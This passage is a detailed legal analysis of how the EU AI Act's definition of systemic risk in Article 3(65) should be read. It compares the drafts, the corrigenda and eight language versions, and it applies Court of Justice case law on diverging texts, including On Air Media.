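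It is also uncertain whether the lawyer-linguists made the change to "or". According to a footnote in the English text of March, legal-linguistic finalisation had not yet taken place. The Spanish version, the European Parliament's *Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), describes the finalisation as partial and already has "o" ("or"). Going by the English footnote, the negotiators or their staff could have made the change late. But the March text has new numbering and many small improvements in style, so the editing had clearly begun.

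The word "or" more likely came from an editor than from a political decision, because there is no trace of such a decision and the pattern in the other definitions is hard to explain otherwise. It need not have been a mistake, since the editor may have asked the negotiators or seen that the January wording left out dangerous models with few users.

If the change was deliberate, it is good evidence that reach and the listed harms are alternatives. If it was editorial, a provider can argue that the substance stayed as it was in January and that a case based on reach still needs a listed harm. But restoring "and" would also restore the requirement of reach for every other risk, including the biological weapon in the example above. A court would be reluctant to accept that result because it undermines a system based mainly on capabilities.

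### The corrigendum and later corrections

The finalised text returned to the Parliament in April as a corrigendum to its March position. Under Rule 241 of the rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2023), the Parliament's President must seek the other institutions' agreement before correcting a text agreed with them. The corrigendum of 16 April corrected language, numbering and references, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). Members raised no objection on 24 April, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). The Parliament thereby approved a text that EU legal experts had not validated when it voted in March.

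The corrigendum kept "or" rather than restoring "and". The final Act's English definition, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, matches the March text word for word. If "or" was an error, the lawyer-linguists missed a second opportunity to correct it before the Official Journal published the Act on 12 July 2024.

Small errors that reversed the meaning did get through this process. The published German definition of a biometric categorisation system lacked the word "nicht" ("not"), which turned an exception into a requirement. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025), a set of draft corrections from September 2025, restores the word. In December the Council proposed adding a missing "niet" to recital 19 of the Dutch version, which wrongly stated that the rules on publicly accessible spaces cover online spaces.

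These examples show that a finalised text can still be wrong, but that the institutions look for such errors and correct them. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) of March concerns the Czech version, and in April the Council circulated corrections to the Spanish and Dutch versions. None of these four drafts concerns the English text, and the legislature did not change the definition when it amended other parts of Article 3 in July 2026. The lack of a correction counts only slightly in favour of "or", because the procedure behind the drafts is for obvious errors, and a conjunction that makes sense either way is not an obvious error.

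### How much weight the drafts carry in court

The Court of Justice accepts drafting history as an aid to interpretation. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (Case C-583/11 P, 2013), it had to decide whether the term "regulatory act" in the EU treaties includes legislation. It held that a court must consider a provision's wording, aims and context, and that the provision's origins may also provide relevant information. The treaties do not define "regulatory act", so the Court looked at the preparatory work for the failed Constitutional Treaty, where the provision originated, and found support there for excluding legislation.

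An older judgment, *Antonissen* (Case C-292/89, 1991), limits the use of drafting history. The Council had recorded a declaration in its minutes about how long people could stay in another member state to look for work. The Court refused to use the declaration to interpret the legislation because nothing in the wording of the provision referred to it. The January draft is a better source than a declaration in the minutes, since it is an earlier version of the provision itself. But a provider relying on the draft would face a similar difficulty, because the adopted text does not express the requirement and has "or" where the draft had "and".

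The drafts should therefore carry most weight where the final wording is unclear. They are useful evidence that "their reach" means the reach of the models, and they give some support to an economic reading of "Union market". They are a much weaker reason to read "or" as "and", because the Parliament and the Council both adopted the text with "or", and their votes made it law regardless of who introduced the word.

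## The clause in the other official languages

The German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch, Italian and Swedish versions of Article 3(65) all have "or" between reach and the negative effects. They differ on what has the impact on the Union market, whose reach counts, and what must be able to spread along the value chain.

The differences matter because the EU enacts its laws in 24 official languages and each version is equally binding. A lawyer cannot dismiss the Spanish text as a translation, even though the negotiators worked on English drafts. The Court of Justice has a rule for versions that diverge, but a court needs it only if the divergence affects the case.

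The other languages also help with the four ambiguities in the English sentence, because many of them mark number or gender where English does not. In the table, "capabilities or models" means that the grammar fits either noun.

| Version | Between the causes | What has the market impact | Whose reach | What can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | "or" | Open: "having" | Capabilities or models: "their reach" | Open: "that can be propagated" |
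| German | "oder" | The risk: "ein Risiko, das … hat" ("a risk that … has") | Capabilities or models: "deren Reichweite" ("their reach") | The impacts: "die sich … verbreiten können" ("that can spread", plural) |
| French | "ou" | Open: "ayant" ("having") | Capabilities or models: "leur portée" ("their reach") | The risk: "pouvant être propagé" ("able to be propagated", masculine singular) |
| Spanish | "o" | Capabilities or models: "que tienen" ("which have") | Probably capabilities or models: "su alcance" ("its reach" or "their reach") | The risk: "que puede propagarse" ("which can spread", singular) |
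| Portuguese | "ou" | Capabilities or models: "que têm" ("that have") | Probably capabilities or models: "seu alcance" ("its reach" or "their reach") | The risk or the impact: "que se pode propagar" ("which can spread", singular) |
| Dutch | "of" | Capabilities or models: "die … hebben" ("which … have") | Capabilities or models: "hun bereik" ("their reach") | The risk: "en dat … kan worden verspreid" ("and that … can be spread") |
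| Italian | "o" | The risk: "avente" ("having", singular) | The risk: "sua portata" ("its reach") | The risk or the impact: "che può propagarsi" ("which can spread", singular) |
| Swedish | "eller" | Probably the risk: "och som påverkar" ("and that affects") | Probably the risk: "sin räckvidd" ("its own reach") | Probably the risk: "och som kan spridas" ("and that can be spread") |

### The word "or"

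A provider who argues that a case based on reach also needs a listed harm has to read "or" as "and". None of these eight language versions supports that reading. The other sixteen, including the Polish and Danish, are equally binding, and an "and" in any of them would reopen the question.

The agreement between the language versions is weaker as evidence of what the legislature intended. It probably reflects a single decision in the English text, since translators presumably followed that text and would have copied "or" whether a negotiator or an editor had put it there. An error in the Dutch text suggests that the versions closely tracked the English edits. In early 2024, "a" replaced "the" in the English definition of a national competent authority. The published Dutch definition has "een de markttoezichtautoriteit", literally "a the market surveillance authority", as if somebody had inserted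 the new article and forgotten to delete the old one.

Several versions also make clear what "or" joins. The English version repeats "due to", which leaves some room for the wide scope, where negative effects would be enough without any market impact. The French version uses "en raison de" ("because of") only once, in the phrase "en raison de leur portée ou d'effets négatifs" ("because of their reach or of negative effects"). "D'effets" makes sense only together with "en raison", which belongs to the phrase about the market impact, so the negative effects must be a cause of that impact. The Spanish and Italian versions are built the same way.

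German word order has the same effect. Ukrow reprints the German text in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a commentary from the media regulator of Rhineland-Palatinate. Both causes come before "erhebliche Auswirkungen auf den Unionsmarkt hat" ("has significant impacts on the Union market"), and "hat" is the only verb either can go with.

The Portuguese, Dutch and Swedish versions repeat their words for "due to", as the English does, so the wide scope remains possible in them. But the narrow scope fits all eight versions, while the wide scope fits only these four. This is a good argument for the narrow scope, although the choice makes no difference to a case based on reach.

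### Where the versions do have "and"

The English text separates the conditions of Article 3(65) only with commas. Some other language versions join them with "and", which makes it clearer that a risk must meet all of them.

The Swedish text (European Union, 2024) is the plainest. It describes a risk that is specifically linked to high-impact capabilities, "och som påverkar" ("and that affects") the market, "och som kan spridas" ("and that can be spread") through the value chain. The German text joins the specificity condition to the impact condition with "und" ("and"), and the Dutch text introduces the propagation condition with "en dat" ("and that").

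Wide use of an older, cheaper model cannot satisfy the definition, because the Swedish and German texts require both the market impact and a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

The Swedish wording of the specificity condition is also slightly looser than the English. "Specifikt kopplad till" means "specifically linked to", and a risk can be linked to advanced capabilities while also existing, in a milder form, in weaker models. The Swedish wording therefore fits the test by degree, which Hacker and colleagues prefer, better than the test by category. But it gives the test by degree only a little support, because the other six versions use phrases such as "spécifique aux" and "específico de", which are as strict as the English.

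### Whether the risk or the model has the impact

The versions differ most on what has the significant impact on the market. In German, the singular verb "hat" has "ein Risiko, das" ("a risk that") as its subject. The Italian participle "avente" is also singular; for capabilities or models it would be "aventi". In Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese the verb is plural, so its subject cannot be a single risk. French "ayant", like English "having", has the same form for every noun.

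Swedish verbs do not show number, so the verb form does not show whether the subject after "och" is the risk or the AI models. The risk is more likely because the sentence defines a risk, but "och" could also continue a shorter clause about the capacity that AI models have.

This difference could change the outcome for, say, a frontier model that has fifty million users in the Union and has already lowered the price of translation and programming. The model also has a legal research function that no weaker model can match. A few hundred law firms use this function, and it occasionally makes expensive mistakes.

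- **In German and Italian**, the Commission would have to show that the risk of these mistakes has a significant impact on the Union market. Losses at a few hundred firms would probably not be enough.
- **In Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese**, it could point to the model's own impact on prices. The mistakes would then be a systemic risk if they were specific to high-impact capabilities and could spread at scale.

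On the second approach, wide use of a frontier model would satisfy the impact condition for every risk, however small, that the model presents. Only the specificity and propagation conditions would limit which risks the provider has to assess.

The punctuation could take this further. In the European Union's (2024) Portuguese text, no comma separates the models from "que têm", so the clause limits the definition to models or capabilities with a significant market impact. The European Union's Spanish text has a comma before "que tienen", and the Dutch text has one before "die". In both languages, a comma in this position normally introduces extra information. Translated literally, the Spanish text describes a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, "which have considerable repercussions" on the Union market. On this reading, nobody would have to prove the impact,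 because the law would state it as a fact.

A court is unlikely to read the clause as a remark about models in general, because the distinction between actual and reasonably foreseeable effects would serve a purpose in a test but not in such a remark. The punctuation is also weak evidence of intent, because Spanish and Portuguese have nearly the same comma rule, yet the translators punctuated the same English sentence differently.

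The German and Italian wording makes more sense as a definition of a *risk*. It also gives providers a more sensible duty, which is to focus on dangers with large consequences rather than minor faults in popular products. Still, three equally binding versions have a plural verb that cannot refer to the risk, and the Commission's FAQ attributes the impact to the model. One reading of the scope of "or" fits every version in the table, but neither reading of this clause does, so a court would have to decide the clause's meaning on grounds other than grammar.

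### Whose reach counts

French "leur" and Dutch "hun" mean "their", so the reach cannot belong to the risk. German "deren" also rules out the risk, because the neuter noun "Risiko" would require "dessen". Spanish "su" and Portuguese "seu" can mean either "its" or "their", but they follow a plural verb and most naturally refer to its subject. These five versions support the ordinary understanding that reach means how widely a model is used, although none of them makes clear whether the reach is that of the models or of their capabilities.

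In Italian, by contrast, the risk has both the impact and the reach. The subject of "avente" is the risk, and "sua" refers to a single owner, whereas "loro" would be needed for the models. In Swedish, "sin" refers to the subject of its own clause, so whatever has the impact also has the reach, probably the risk again.

A risk has no users, so its reach must be how far the harm could extend. This reading is easy in Italian because "portata" also means scope or extent. In the European Union's (2024) Italian text, Article 7(2), on adding high-risk uses of AI, refers to "la portata potenziale di tale danno" ("the potential extent of such harm"). This meaning is less likely in Dutch, where Article 3(65) uses "bereik" but Article 3(53) uses a different word, "reikwijdte", for the geographical scope of a test.

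The two meanings usually lead to the same result, since a fault in a widely used model can affect many people. The results can differ when a model has few users but could do widespread damage. For example, if ten investment firms used a frontier model to trade, an error in it could cost small investors across the Union a lot of money. The model's own reach is narrow, so the English text would probably require an argument that the losses harm society as a whole. The reach limb of the Italian text could cover the risk directly, because the risk extends much further than the model does.

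The Italian wording can be stricter for a widely used model. The fault in the legal research function affects a few hundred firms, and the model's other 49 million or so users don't widen its reach. Under the Italian text, user numbers are useful evidence only if they show how many people the harm could affect. A careful reader of the English text should reach much the same conclusion, but the Italian text makes it harder to treat a large user base as sufficient on its own.

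The reason Italian and Swedish differ from the rest is unclear. Their wording may be left over from the January 2024 draft, which had "its reach", or the translators may have decided that "having" describes the risk and adjusted the possessive to match. If the wording is a leftover, it is weak evidence of what the final text should mean, although it remains binding.

### What must be able to spread

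The French participle "propagé" is masculine and singular, so it agrees with "risque". It would be "propagée" if it described the market impact, because "incidence" is feminine, and "propagés" if it described the negative effects.

Spanish also points to the risk, since "puede" is singular while "repercusiones" and "efectos" are both plural. In Dutch, "en dat" refers back to the earlier "risico dat" ("risk that"). The Italian and Portuguese verbs are singular, which excludes the negative effects but not the market impact, because "impatto" and "impacto" are singular too. In German, the plural "können" excludes the risk. Its subject is most likely "Auswirkungen", the impacts on the market, which come just before the clause. The Code of Practice also treats the impact as what spreads.

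The English sentence can be read as applying the propagation condition only to the negative effects. The grammar rules out this reading in French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch, and makes it unlikely in German and Swedish. Anyone who relies on reach will therefore probably have to prove propagation as well.

Whether it is the risk or its impact that must spread will rarely matter. In an outage, for example, both the fault and the financial losses pass from the companies selling products built on the model to their customers.

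The length of the chain could matter more. The English text requires propagation "across the value chain", but five versions refer to the *whole* chain:

- **German:** "die gesamte Wertschöpfungskette"
- **Spanish:** "toda la cadena de valor"
- **Italian:** "l'intera catena del valore"
- **Dutch:** "de hele waardeketen"
- **Swedish:** "hela värdekedjan"

French has "tout au long de" ("all along"), which is close to this, while Portuguese has only "ao longo da" ("along the").

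A sudden rise in a model's price would affect every company that has built a product on it, but if those companies absorbed the cost, their customers would notice nothing and the harm would stop partway along the value chain. Under the English text, a lawyer could argue that hundreds of affected companies are enough. That is harder to argue where the text refers to the whole chain. The Commission could fairly reply that the risk only has to be *capable* of spreading, and that companies often pass higher costs on. An outage would meet either wording. The stricter wording is therefore a modest obstacle, but it affects the commercial harms that depend most on the reach limb.

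### Differences in the list of interests

The Italian list has four interests where the English has five. It includes public health, "sicurezza", fundamental rights and society as a whole, but omits public security. "Sicurezza" means both safety and security, so the translator may have thought a second mention was unnecessary. However, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch and Swedish also use one word for both ideas and still list them separately, as in the Spanish "la seguridad, la seguridad pública". Article 3(45) of the Italian text uses "sicurezza pubblica", so the term was available. The omission seems at least as likely to be an oversight as a deliberate choice.

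The omission should not change any outcome. If a model helped someone plan an attack on a power station, the danger would fall under "sicurezza" in its ordinary sense, and also under society as a whole if the attack was large enough.

The Dutch list has "gezondheid" ("health") instead of public health. Although the word alone could include an injury to one patient, the risk must also be able to spread on a large scale, and a danger to the health of very many patients is also a danger to public health. The French list has "sûreté" for safety, although recital 140 uses "sécurité" in a similar list. Since Article 3(65) also lists "sécurité publique", the choice of word makes no practical difference.

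None of the seven lists includes property, income or any other purely economic interest, so a widespread commercial loss that does not harm society as a whole can qualify only through the reach limb.

### "Harm", "impact" and "Union market"

Every risk under Article 3(2) requires harm, which is "Schaden" in the German text and "danno" in the Italian. Both words ordinarily cover financial loss, perhaps more readily than the English "harm" does. This gives some support to the view that lost income can be enough under the reach limb.

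Other versions also weaken an argument based on the English word "impact". Because "high-impact capabilities" and "significant impact" share a noun, someone might argue that a model with the first automatically has the second. The argument works equally well in Italian and Portuguese, which repeat "impatto" and "impacto". But four versions use different nouns:

| Version | In "high-impact capabilities" | In "significant impact on the Union market" |
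|---|---|---|
| German | "Wirkkraft" | "Auswirkungen" |
| French | "impact" | "incidence" |
| Spanish | "impacto" | "repercusiones" |
| Dutch | "impact" | "gevolgen" |

The market impact is therefore better read as a separate requirement. This reading also fits the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), which does not mention markets.

Dutch uses "gevolgen" ("consequences") again for the negative effects, so the clause describes a risk involving significant consequences for the market because of negative consequences for health, safety and so on. The repetition makes the two look more alike than they do in English, which supports Hacker and colleagues' view that damage to fundamental rights can itself count as damage to the market. The support is slight because "vanwege" ("because of") still makes one set of consequences the cause of the other.

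The German and Italian versions also favour the economic sense of "Union market", because they use the same term in Article 3(65) ("Unionsmarkt", "mercato dell'Unione") as in Articles 3(9) and 3(10). Translators who read the phrase more broadly in Article 3(65), for example as a legal order founded on rights, could have chosen different words.

### Corrections and slips

*Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the consolidated Swedish text, links to a corrigendum dated 9 October 2025. Judging by its date, this may be the published form of the draft corrections that the Council circulated that September. The phrase "sin räckvidd" should be checked against the corrigendum before anyone relies on it. The Spanish and Dutch verbs should also be checked for corrections, since the Council circulated drafts for both versions in April 2026.

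Reprints need the same care because they can reproduce an uncorrected version of the Act. The German text in Ukrow's commentary, for example, still lacks the "nicht" that the Council's September 2025 draft restores.

The Italian text omits a preposition in Article 3(63), two points before the definition of systemic risk, where it has "caratterizzato una generalità significativa" ("characterised a significant generality"). The error is harmless because every reader can see what the sentence means. An error in a possessive or a verb ending is harder to notice because the sentence still reads well, but with a different meaning.

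A court should therefore be cautious about any argument that depends on one small word in one version. The French "propagé" differs from "propagée" by a single letter, but Spanish and Dutch grammar independently leads to the same reading. Only the Swedish "sin", which is less certain, supports the Italian "sua", while in French, Dutch and German the reach cannot be the risk's. Article 3(65) is better read as referring to the reach of the models, with the Italian wording as a reminder to ask how far the harm itself would extend.

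## On Air Media and the Court's rule for diverging language versions

When the language versions of an EU act differ, the Court of Justice compares them and then interprets the provision by its purpose and the general scheme of the rules it belongs to. No version prevails merely because it was the original or because most of the others agree with it. Applied to Article 3(65), this method favours the reading that the *risk* must have the impact on the Union market. It also makes the reference to the "whole" value chain less of an obstacle than it looks, but it does not settle whether purely commercial losses count.

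A company that followed an EU law as written in its own language may still be fined under an interpretation it did not expect. In *On Air Media* (Joined Cases C-416/24 and C-417/24, 9 October 2025), the Court protected two Romanian companies that had relied on a mistranslation, but its reasons would rarely apply to an AI provider.

### Why all versions bind equally

Article 55 of the Treaty on European Union makes the Treaty equally authentic in 24 languages. Ordinary legislation such as the AI Act has no equally explicit rule. Regulation 1/1958, which governs the languages of the EU institutions, only requires them to draft regulations and publish the Official Journal in the official languages. The language versions of ordinary legislation therefore owe their equal status mainly to case law, as Van der Jeught (2025) explains in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*.

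The Maltese text of the AI Act counts as much as the German, because a version's weight does not depend on how many people speak the language or on which language the negotiators worked in. In *Van der Vecht* (1967), a man who lived in the Netherlands was seriously injured on a bus to his job in Belgium, and the Dutch text of a regulation suggested that Belgian insurance law applied. The advocate general, a member of the Court who advises the judges, wanted to follow the French text because the preparatory documents were in French. The Court instead relied on the meaning shared by the French, German and Italian texts.

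The English version of an EU law has no special status. In *Milk Marketing Board v Cricket St Thomas* (1990), which Fenech Farrugia Fiott Legal quotes in *Language Inconsistencies In EU Regulations* (2022), the Court refused to let the English version override the others. A party therefore cannot win a case about the AI Act simply by showing that the negotiators wrote in English.

### How the Court developed its rule

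*Erich Stauder v City of Ulm, Sozialamt* (1969) concerned cheap butter for people on welfare. The German and Dutch versions of a Commission decision required a coupon with the buyer's name on it, while the French and Italian versions only required one that referred to the buyer individually. The versions were evenly split, so the Court had no majority to follow. It asked what the Commission had intended and what aim the decision served, and held that the most liberal interpretation prevails if it is enough to achieve that aim. The Court found support in the drafting history, because a committee had proposed removing the name requirement.

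A provider that cites *Stauder* in favour of whichever reading of Article 3(65) burdens it least would first have to show that the AI Act can still achieve its aims under that reading. In *Stauder*, the milder rule still served the purpose of the butter scheme because shops could check coupons without names, for example by numbering them. A narrower definition of systemic risk, by contrast, would leave some dangers unassessed.

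The formula the Court still uses appears in *Régina v Pierre Bouchereau* (1977). A London court had convicted a French worker of possessing drugs and asked the Court of Justice whether recommending his deportation would be a "measure" under a directive on free movement. The Court of Justice held that where language versions diverge, the purpose and general scheme of the rules determine the meaning.

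In *CILFIT* (1982), Italy's Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether it had to refer a question of EU law even when the answer seemed obvious. The Court replied that a court of last instance may decide for itself if there is no reasonable doubt, but that interpreting EU law involves comparing the equally authentic language versions. It added that EU law has its own terminology, so a term can mean something different in EU law than in national law even when every version agrees. German case law on "Schaden", for example, could not by itself determine what counts as harm under the AI Act.

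*SIA Kurcums Metal v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2012) shows how the structure of a provision can resolve a divergence. A Latvian company imported cables from Russia, and the tax authority demanded anti-dumping duties, other taxes and a fine. The Latvian version of the regulation omitted the relevant customs code, which every other version included. But the same article described the goods in words, and that description covered the cables. The Court therefore treated the missing code as an obvious editing mistake that did not exempt them.

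In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court confirmed *CILFIT* but made it more practical by holding that a national court of last instance does not have to examine every language version of a provision. The court must still bear in mind the differences it knows about, especially those that the parties have pointed out and that have proved correct. A lawyer who wants a court to consider the Italian "sua portata" therefore has good reason to raise it.

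The Court of Justice of the European Union repeats in its summary of *On Air Media* that interpretation by purpose must not deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. This limit on the rule protects the word "or" in Article 3(65), which is clear in all eight language versions compared so far. If one of the remaining sixteen differs, the closest precedent is *Ferriere Nord*, in which one version had "and" and the others "or".

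### What must have the market impact

The German and Italian texts require the risk to have the impact on the Union market, while the Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese texts attribute that impact to the models or their capabilities. Under the Court's rule, a court cannot resolve this difference by counting versions. The limit on overriding clear wording does not resolve it either, because each group's wording is clear and the court has to depart from the grammar of one of them.

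The general scheme gives a better answer. Article 51 determines which *models* fall into the category, while Article 3(65) defines the *risks* that providers of those models have to look for. If a model's popularity were enough to meet the impact condition for every fault in it, the condition would not help providers identify those risks.

Article 51 mentions a model's "impact", which shows that the drafters also thought of models as having an impact. But Article 51 classifies models, so the mention is natural there and is little evidence of how to read the definition of a risk.

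The Act's purpose supports the same reading, though less strongly. Article 1(1) aims for a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Attributing the impact to the model fits poorly with dangerous models that have few users, although it would bring more risks within the definition and so might seem more protective. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon may have no noticeable effect on the market today, but the risk would have an enormous effect if it materialised. Because the definition also counts "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a court could probably bring such a model within it on either reading, but it would have to stretch the wording further if the impact had to be the model's.

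The German and Italian reading is therefore the better one for every language version. To adopt it, a court would have to set aside the plural verbs in the Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese versions, but the Court has made larger corrections before.

### How far a risk must be able to spread

It rarely matters whether the risk or its impact must be able to spread, but it can matter how far along the value chain the spread must reach. Five language versions refer to the *whole* value chain, so a provider could argue that a price increase falls outside the definition if the companies that build on its model absorb the cost.

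Neither of the Act's main aims supports such a strict reading. It would make protection depend on whether a company in the middle happened to absorb the damage. It would not help the internal market either, since losses at hundreds of companies disturb that market whether or not their customers also pay more. The Act's general scheme also weighs against the strict reading, because Article 3(68) treats the companies that build on a model as part of the chain in their own right.

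"Whole" can still exclude a risk that by its nature stays in one place, such as a fault in a tool that only the model's own developer uses. A price increase is not confined in this way, so a court could give all the versions the same meaning without ignoring the stricter word.

### Where the Act's aims pull apart

Interpreting a law by its purpose gives a clear answer only when its purposes support the same reading. They do for an outage that stops hospital software in ten member states, because it both endangers patients and disrupts the market. They also did in a case on compensation for victims of violent crime, which the Court decided one week before *On Air Media*. An Irish tribunal had awarded a man €645.62 for his expenses after an assault permanently damaged his eyesight, but nothing for pain and suffering. In one article of the directive at issue, some language versions, including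 the French and Romanian, used a narrower phrase for injuries. According to its case-law digest, the Court interpreted the directive in light of its aim of protecting victims. It held that a compensation scheme may not exclude pain and suffering altogether.

The case gives some support to reading "harm" broadly in the AI Act. It does not support treating every commercial loss as a systemic risk, because the directive was about compensating people who had already suffered harm, while the AI Act regulates products that the legislature also wants companies to develop and sell.

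The aim of a working internal market favours treating the price increase as a systemic risk if thousands of companies depend on the model and have no substitute. But the same aim includes letting companies offer AI across the Union on their own terms, and price changes are a normal part of any market. Article 1(1) also mentions support for innovation, which counts against extra duties. The aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights offers little guidance, since higher software bills rarely affect them.

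A court could reasonably emphasise either side, so it would probably have to rely on the wording, above all the word "or" and the specificity condition.

### The facts and questions in On Air Media

In August 2020, the Commission approved a Romanian scheme to help companies through the COVID-19 pandemic, on the condition that no aid went to companies already "in difficulty" at the end of 2019. The General Block Exemption Regulation, an EU regulation on state aid, defines that term.

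The definition makes an exception for young companies. In the other language versions, a small or medium-sized company that has existed for *less than* three years is not in difficulty merely because it has lost most of its capital. The Romanian version had "at least" three years, so its exception applied to older companies instead of young ones.

On Air Media Professionals and Different Media were 13 and 18 years old and had lost far more than half of their capital. Each received 9,679 lei, about €1,945. The Commission corrected the Romanian text in March 2021, and in 2022 the authorities demanded the money back. A Romanian court agreed with the authorities, relying on the English "original". The companies appealed, arguing that Romanian was also an official language and that the Romanian text had been in force unchanged for more than six years.

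The appeal court in Bacău asked the Court of Justice whether the correction applied from the day the original regulation entered into force and, if so, whether legal certainty and legitimate expectations prevented Romania from recovering the aid. Legal certainty means that people must be able to know precisely what the rules require of them. The principle of legitimate expectations protects people who acted on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source.

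### What the Court decided

The Court answered yes to both questions. The correcting regulation was meant to give the provision one meaning in every language. Its stated entry into force, twenty days after publication, suggests that it applied only to the future, but then two clear and incompatible rules would have coexisted for more than six years.

The companies had therefore never met the conditions for the aid, but they could keep it. The Court found that they had legitimate expectations, based on the conduct of the Romanian authorities, the clear though incorrect text in the Official Journal and the Commission's approval of the scheme. It also held that nobody could criticise them for failing to check the other versions, since the Romanian wording was not difficult to interpret. The advocate general had reached the same conclusion on that point. Szpunar (2025), in *On Air Media Professionals*,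 had described the case as one about aid that a state granted under an incorrect but duly published version.

The judgment separates what a rule means from what happens to somebody who misunderstood it. The Court rejected the Romanian version of the rule entirely, and the companies won only on the consequences of their misunderstanding. The Romanian wording was one of three grounds for their expectations, and the Court did not say whether it would have been enough by itself.

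### The argument about a duty to compare versions

Van der Jeught (2026), in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, welcomes the result but criticises the Court for inconsistency. *CILFIT* and *Consorzio* imply that people cannot fully trust their own language version, yet the Court mentioned neither judgment in *On Air Media*. It also did not explain when readers should doubt their own version. The Romanian rule was arguably odd enough to raise doubts, because it helped long-established companies in trouble and excluded new ones.

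The strongest example in the article is *Heuschen & Schrouff* (2008). A Dutch company imported rice paper from Vietnam and made a mistake in its customs declaration because the Dutch version of a regulation differed from the others. The Dutch authorities had long applied the Dutch wording themselves. An Amsterdam court held that the company did not have to check customs rules in other languages, but the Court of Justice followed the other versions. It also considered the company negligent because an experienced importer should have made enquiries.

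The Dutch importer's case does look inconsistent with *On Air Media*. In both cases the text seemed clear and the national authorities had shared the mistake, yet only the Romanian companies received protection. The best explanation is probably that the Commission had approved the Romanian scheme but thought the Dutch importer should pay. That is a real distinction, but it has little to do with how carefully the companies read the law.

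Van der Jeught concludes that companies and individuals should have no duty to compare language versions. *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making* also argues that comparison is not a rule everyone must always follow, and that its content is unclear. In *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation*, Szabados doubts that the Court's reliance on purpose and context provides enough legal certainty.

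Scholars have proposed two compromises. Van der Jeught discusses a proposal by Michal Bobek, later an advocate general, to ask whether a normally diligent reader would have noticed that something was wrong. Bobek warned that people could set this standard at very different levels. In *Beyond Multilingualism*, Schilling (2010) would balance legitimate expectations against equal treatment in each case, but ultimately prefers a single authentic version of every EU law. Balancing describes the Court's approach in *On Air Media* quite well. A single authentic version would remove the problem for the courts, but most Europeans would have to rely on a translation without legal force.

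### Legal certainty against uniform interpretation

The Court recognised the conflict in *North Kerry Milk* (1977), accepting that reconciling different versions can mean departing from the ordinary meaning of one of them. Some of its later decisions favour one side of the conflict and some the other. In *Privat-Molkerei Borgmann GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Dortmund* (2004), for example, a dairy company faced a penalty for reporting its milk purchases late, and the versions allowed different views of what the deadline meant. The Court held that sending the report before the deadline was enough, since neither the purpose nor the scheme of the regulation ruled that out.

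The table compares that case with others in which someone relied on the version in their own language or had no such version. Most of the examples come from Van der Jeught's two articles.

| Case | Problem with the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Röser* (1986) | The German text left it unclear whether limits on enriching wine covered unfinished wine | The limits applied, and the prosecution could continue |
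| *Borgmann* (2004) | The versions differed on a reporting deadline | The Court accepted the reading that favoured the company |
| *Skoma-Lux* (2007) | The Official Journal had not yet published a Czech text | The authorities could not enforce the rules against the company |
| *Endendijk* (2008) | The Dutch text regulated "chains" for calves, and the farmer used rope | The rules covered rope, but the Dutch court imposed no penalty |
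| *Heuschen & Schrouff* (2008) | The Dutch text did not expressly mention the goods | The company had to pay |
| *Kurcums Metal* (2012) | The Latvian text omitted a customs code | The omission did not exempt the goods |
| *On Air Media* (2025) | The Romanian text reversed an exception | The correct rule applied, but the companies kept the aid |

When an official text exists, the Court nearly always insists on one meaning for the whole Union. In *Borgmann*, the lenient reading fitted the purpose of the rules, so the Court adopted it as the uniform one, and the company benefited. *Skoma-Lux* is different because people cannot be bound by a text that the EU never published in their language. The Latvian importer also cited *Skoma-Lux*, but the Court replied that a mistake in a published text is a different problem.

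Possible penalties have not made the Court interpret rules more narrowly. In *Posteshop* (2014), it had to decide whether advertising must be both misleading and unlawfully comparative before the authorities can penalise it. IPPT's *Misleading advertising and unlawful comparative advertising are two independent infringements* quotes the Court's answer that either infringement is enough. The Court reached this answer by considering the general scheme and purpose of the rules.

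Van der Jeught argues that defendants in criminal cases need stronger protection, because people must be able to tell from the law which acts are punishable. On this view, a defendant should get the benefit of the doubt when the version in their own language is wrong or ambiguous, except in cases of bad faith or obvious mistakes. The Dutch court in *Endendijk* came close to this. It found the farmer guilty but imposed no penalty, partly because his case had helped to clarify the law.

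### What an AI provider could rely on

An AI provider can cite a favourable language version in arguing what Article 3(65) means. If the argument fails, the provider must still meet its duties, but the version might help it against a fine for past conduct.

Suppose a German provider of a frontier model left the risk of a sudden price increase out of its assessment because it read the German version's reference to the whole value chain literally, and the Court later held that losses at the companies directly affected can be enough to make a risk systemic. The provider would have to add the risk to its assessment, but it might cite *On Air Media* to contest a fine.

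The provider's position would be weaker than that of the Romanian companies. "At least three years" needed no interpretation, whereas "can spread", "significant" and "at scale" all require judgement, so the provider had reason to look further. No authority had approved its assessment. The Court would expect a frontier model developer to take at least as much care as it expected of an importer of rice paper.

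A provider that reads the English text has even less reason to expect protection, because "having a significant impact" is plainly ambiguous. A provider that switches languages would have a still weaker case. In *Schumacher* (1981), a company based its customs declaration for a shipment of wheat on the German version of a regulation, and Van der Jeught thinks the Court suspected it of using that version as a loophole. An American company that prepares all its compliance documents in English, and turns to the Italian text only after the Commission objects, would invite the same suspicion.

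A provider has more scope to defend itself under Article 101 of the AI Act. The Commission can fine it only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and must respect proportionality when setting the amount. Careful reliance on a clear text is evidence against negligence, and may justify a lower fine even if it does not rule one out. The provider should be able to show that it analysed the text before the dispute began.

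Van der Jeught would leave this kind of fairness to national judges, as in *Endendijk*. That does not fit the rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission imposes the fines itself and providers challenge them before the EU courts. But those courts can provide the same fairness, since Article 101 allows them to cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

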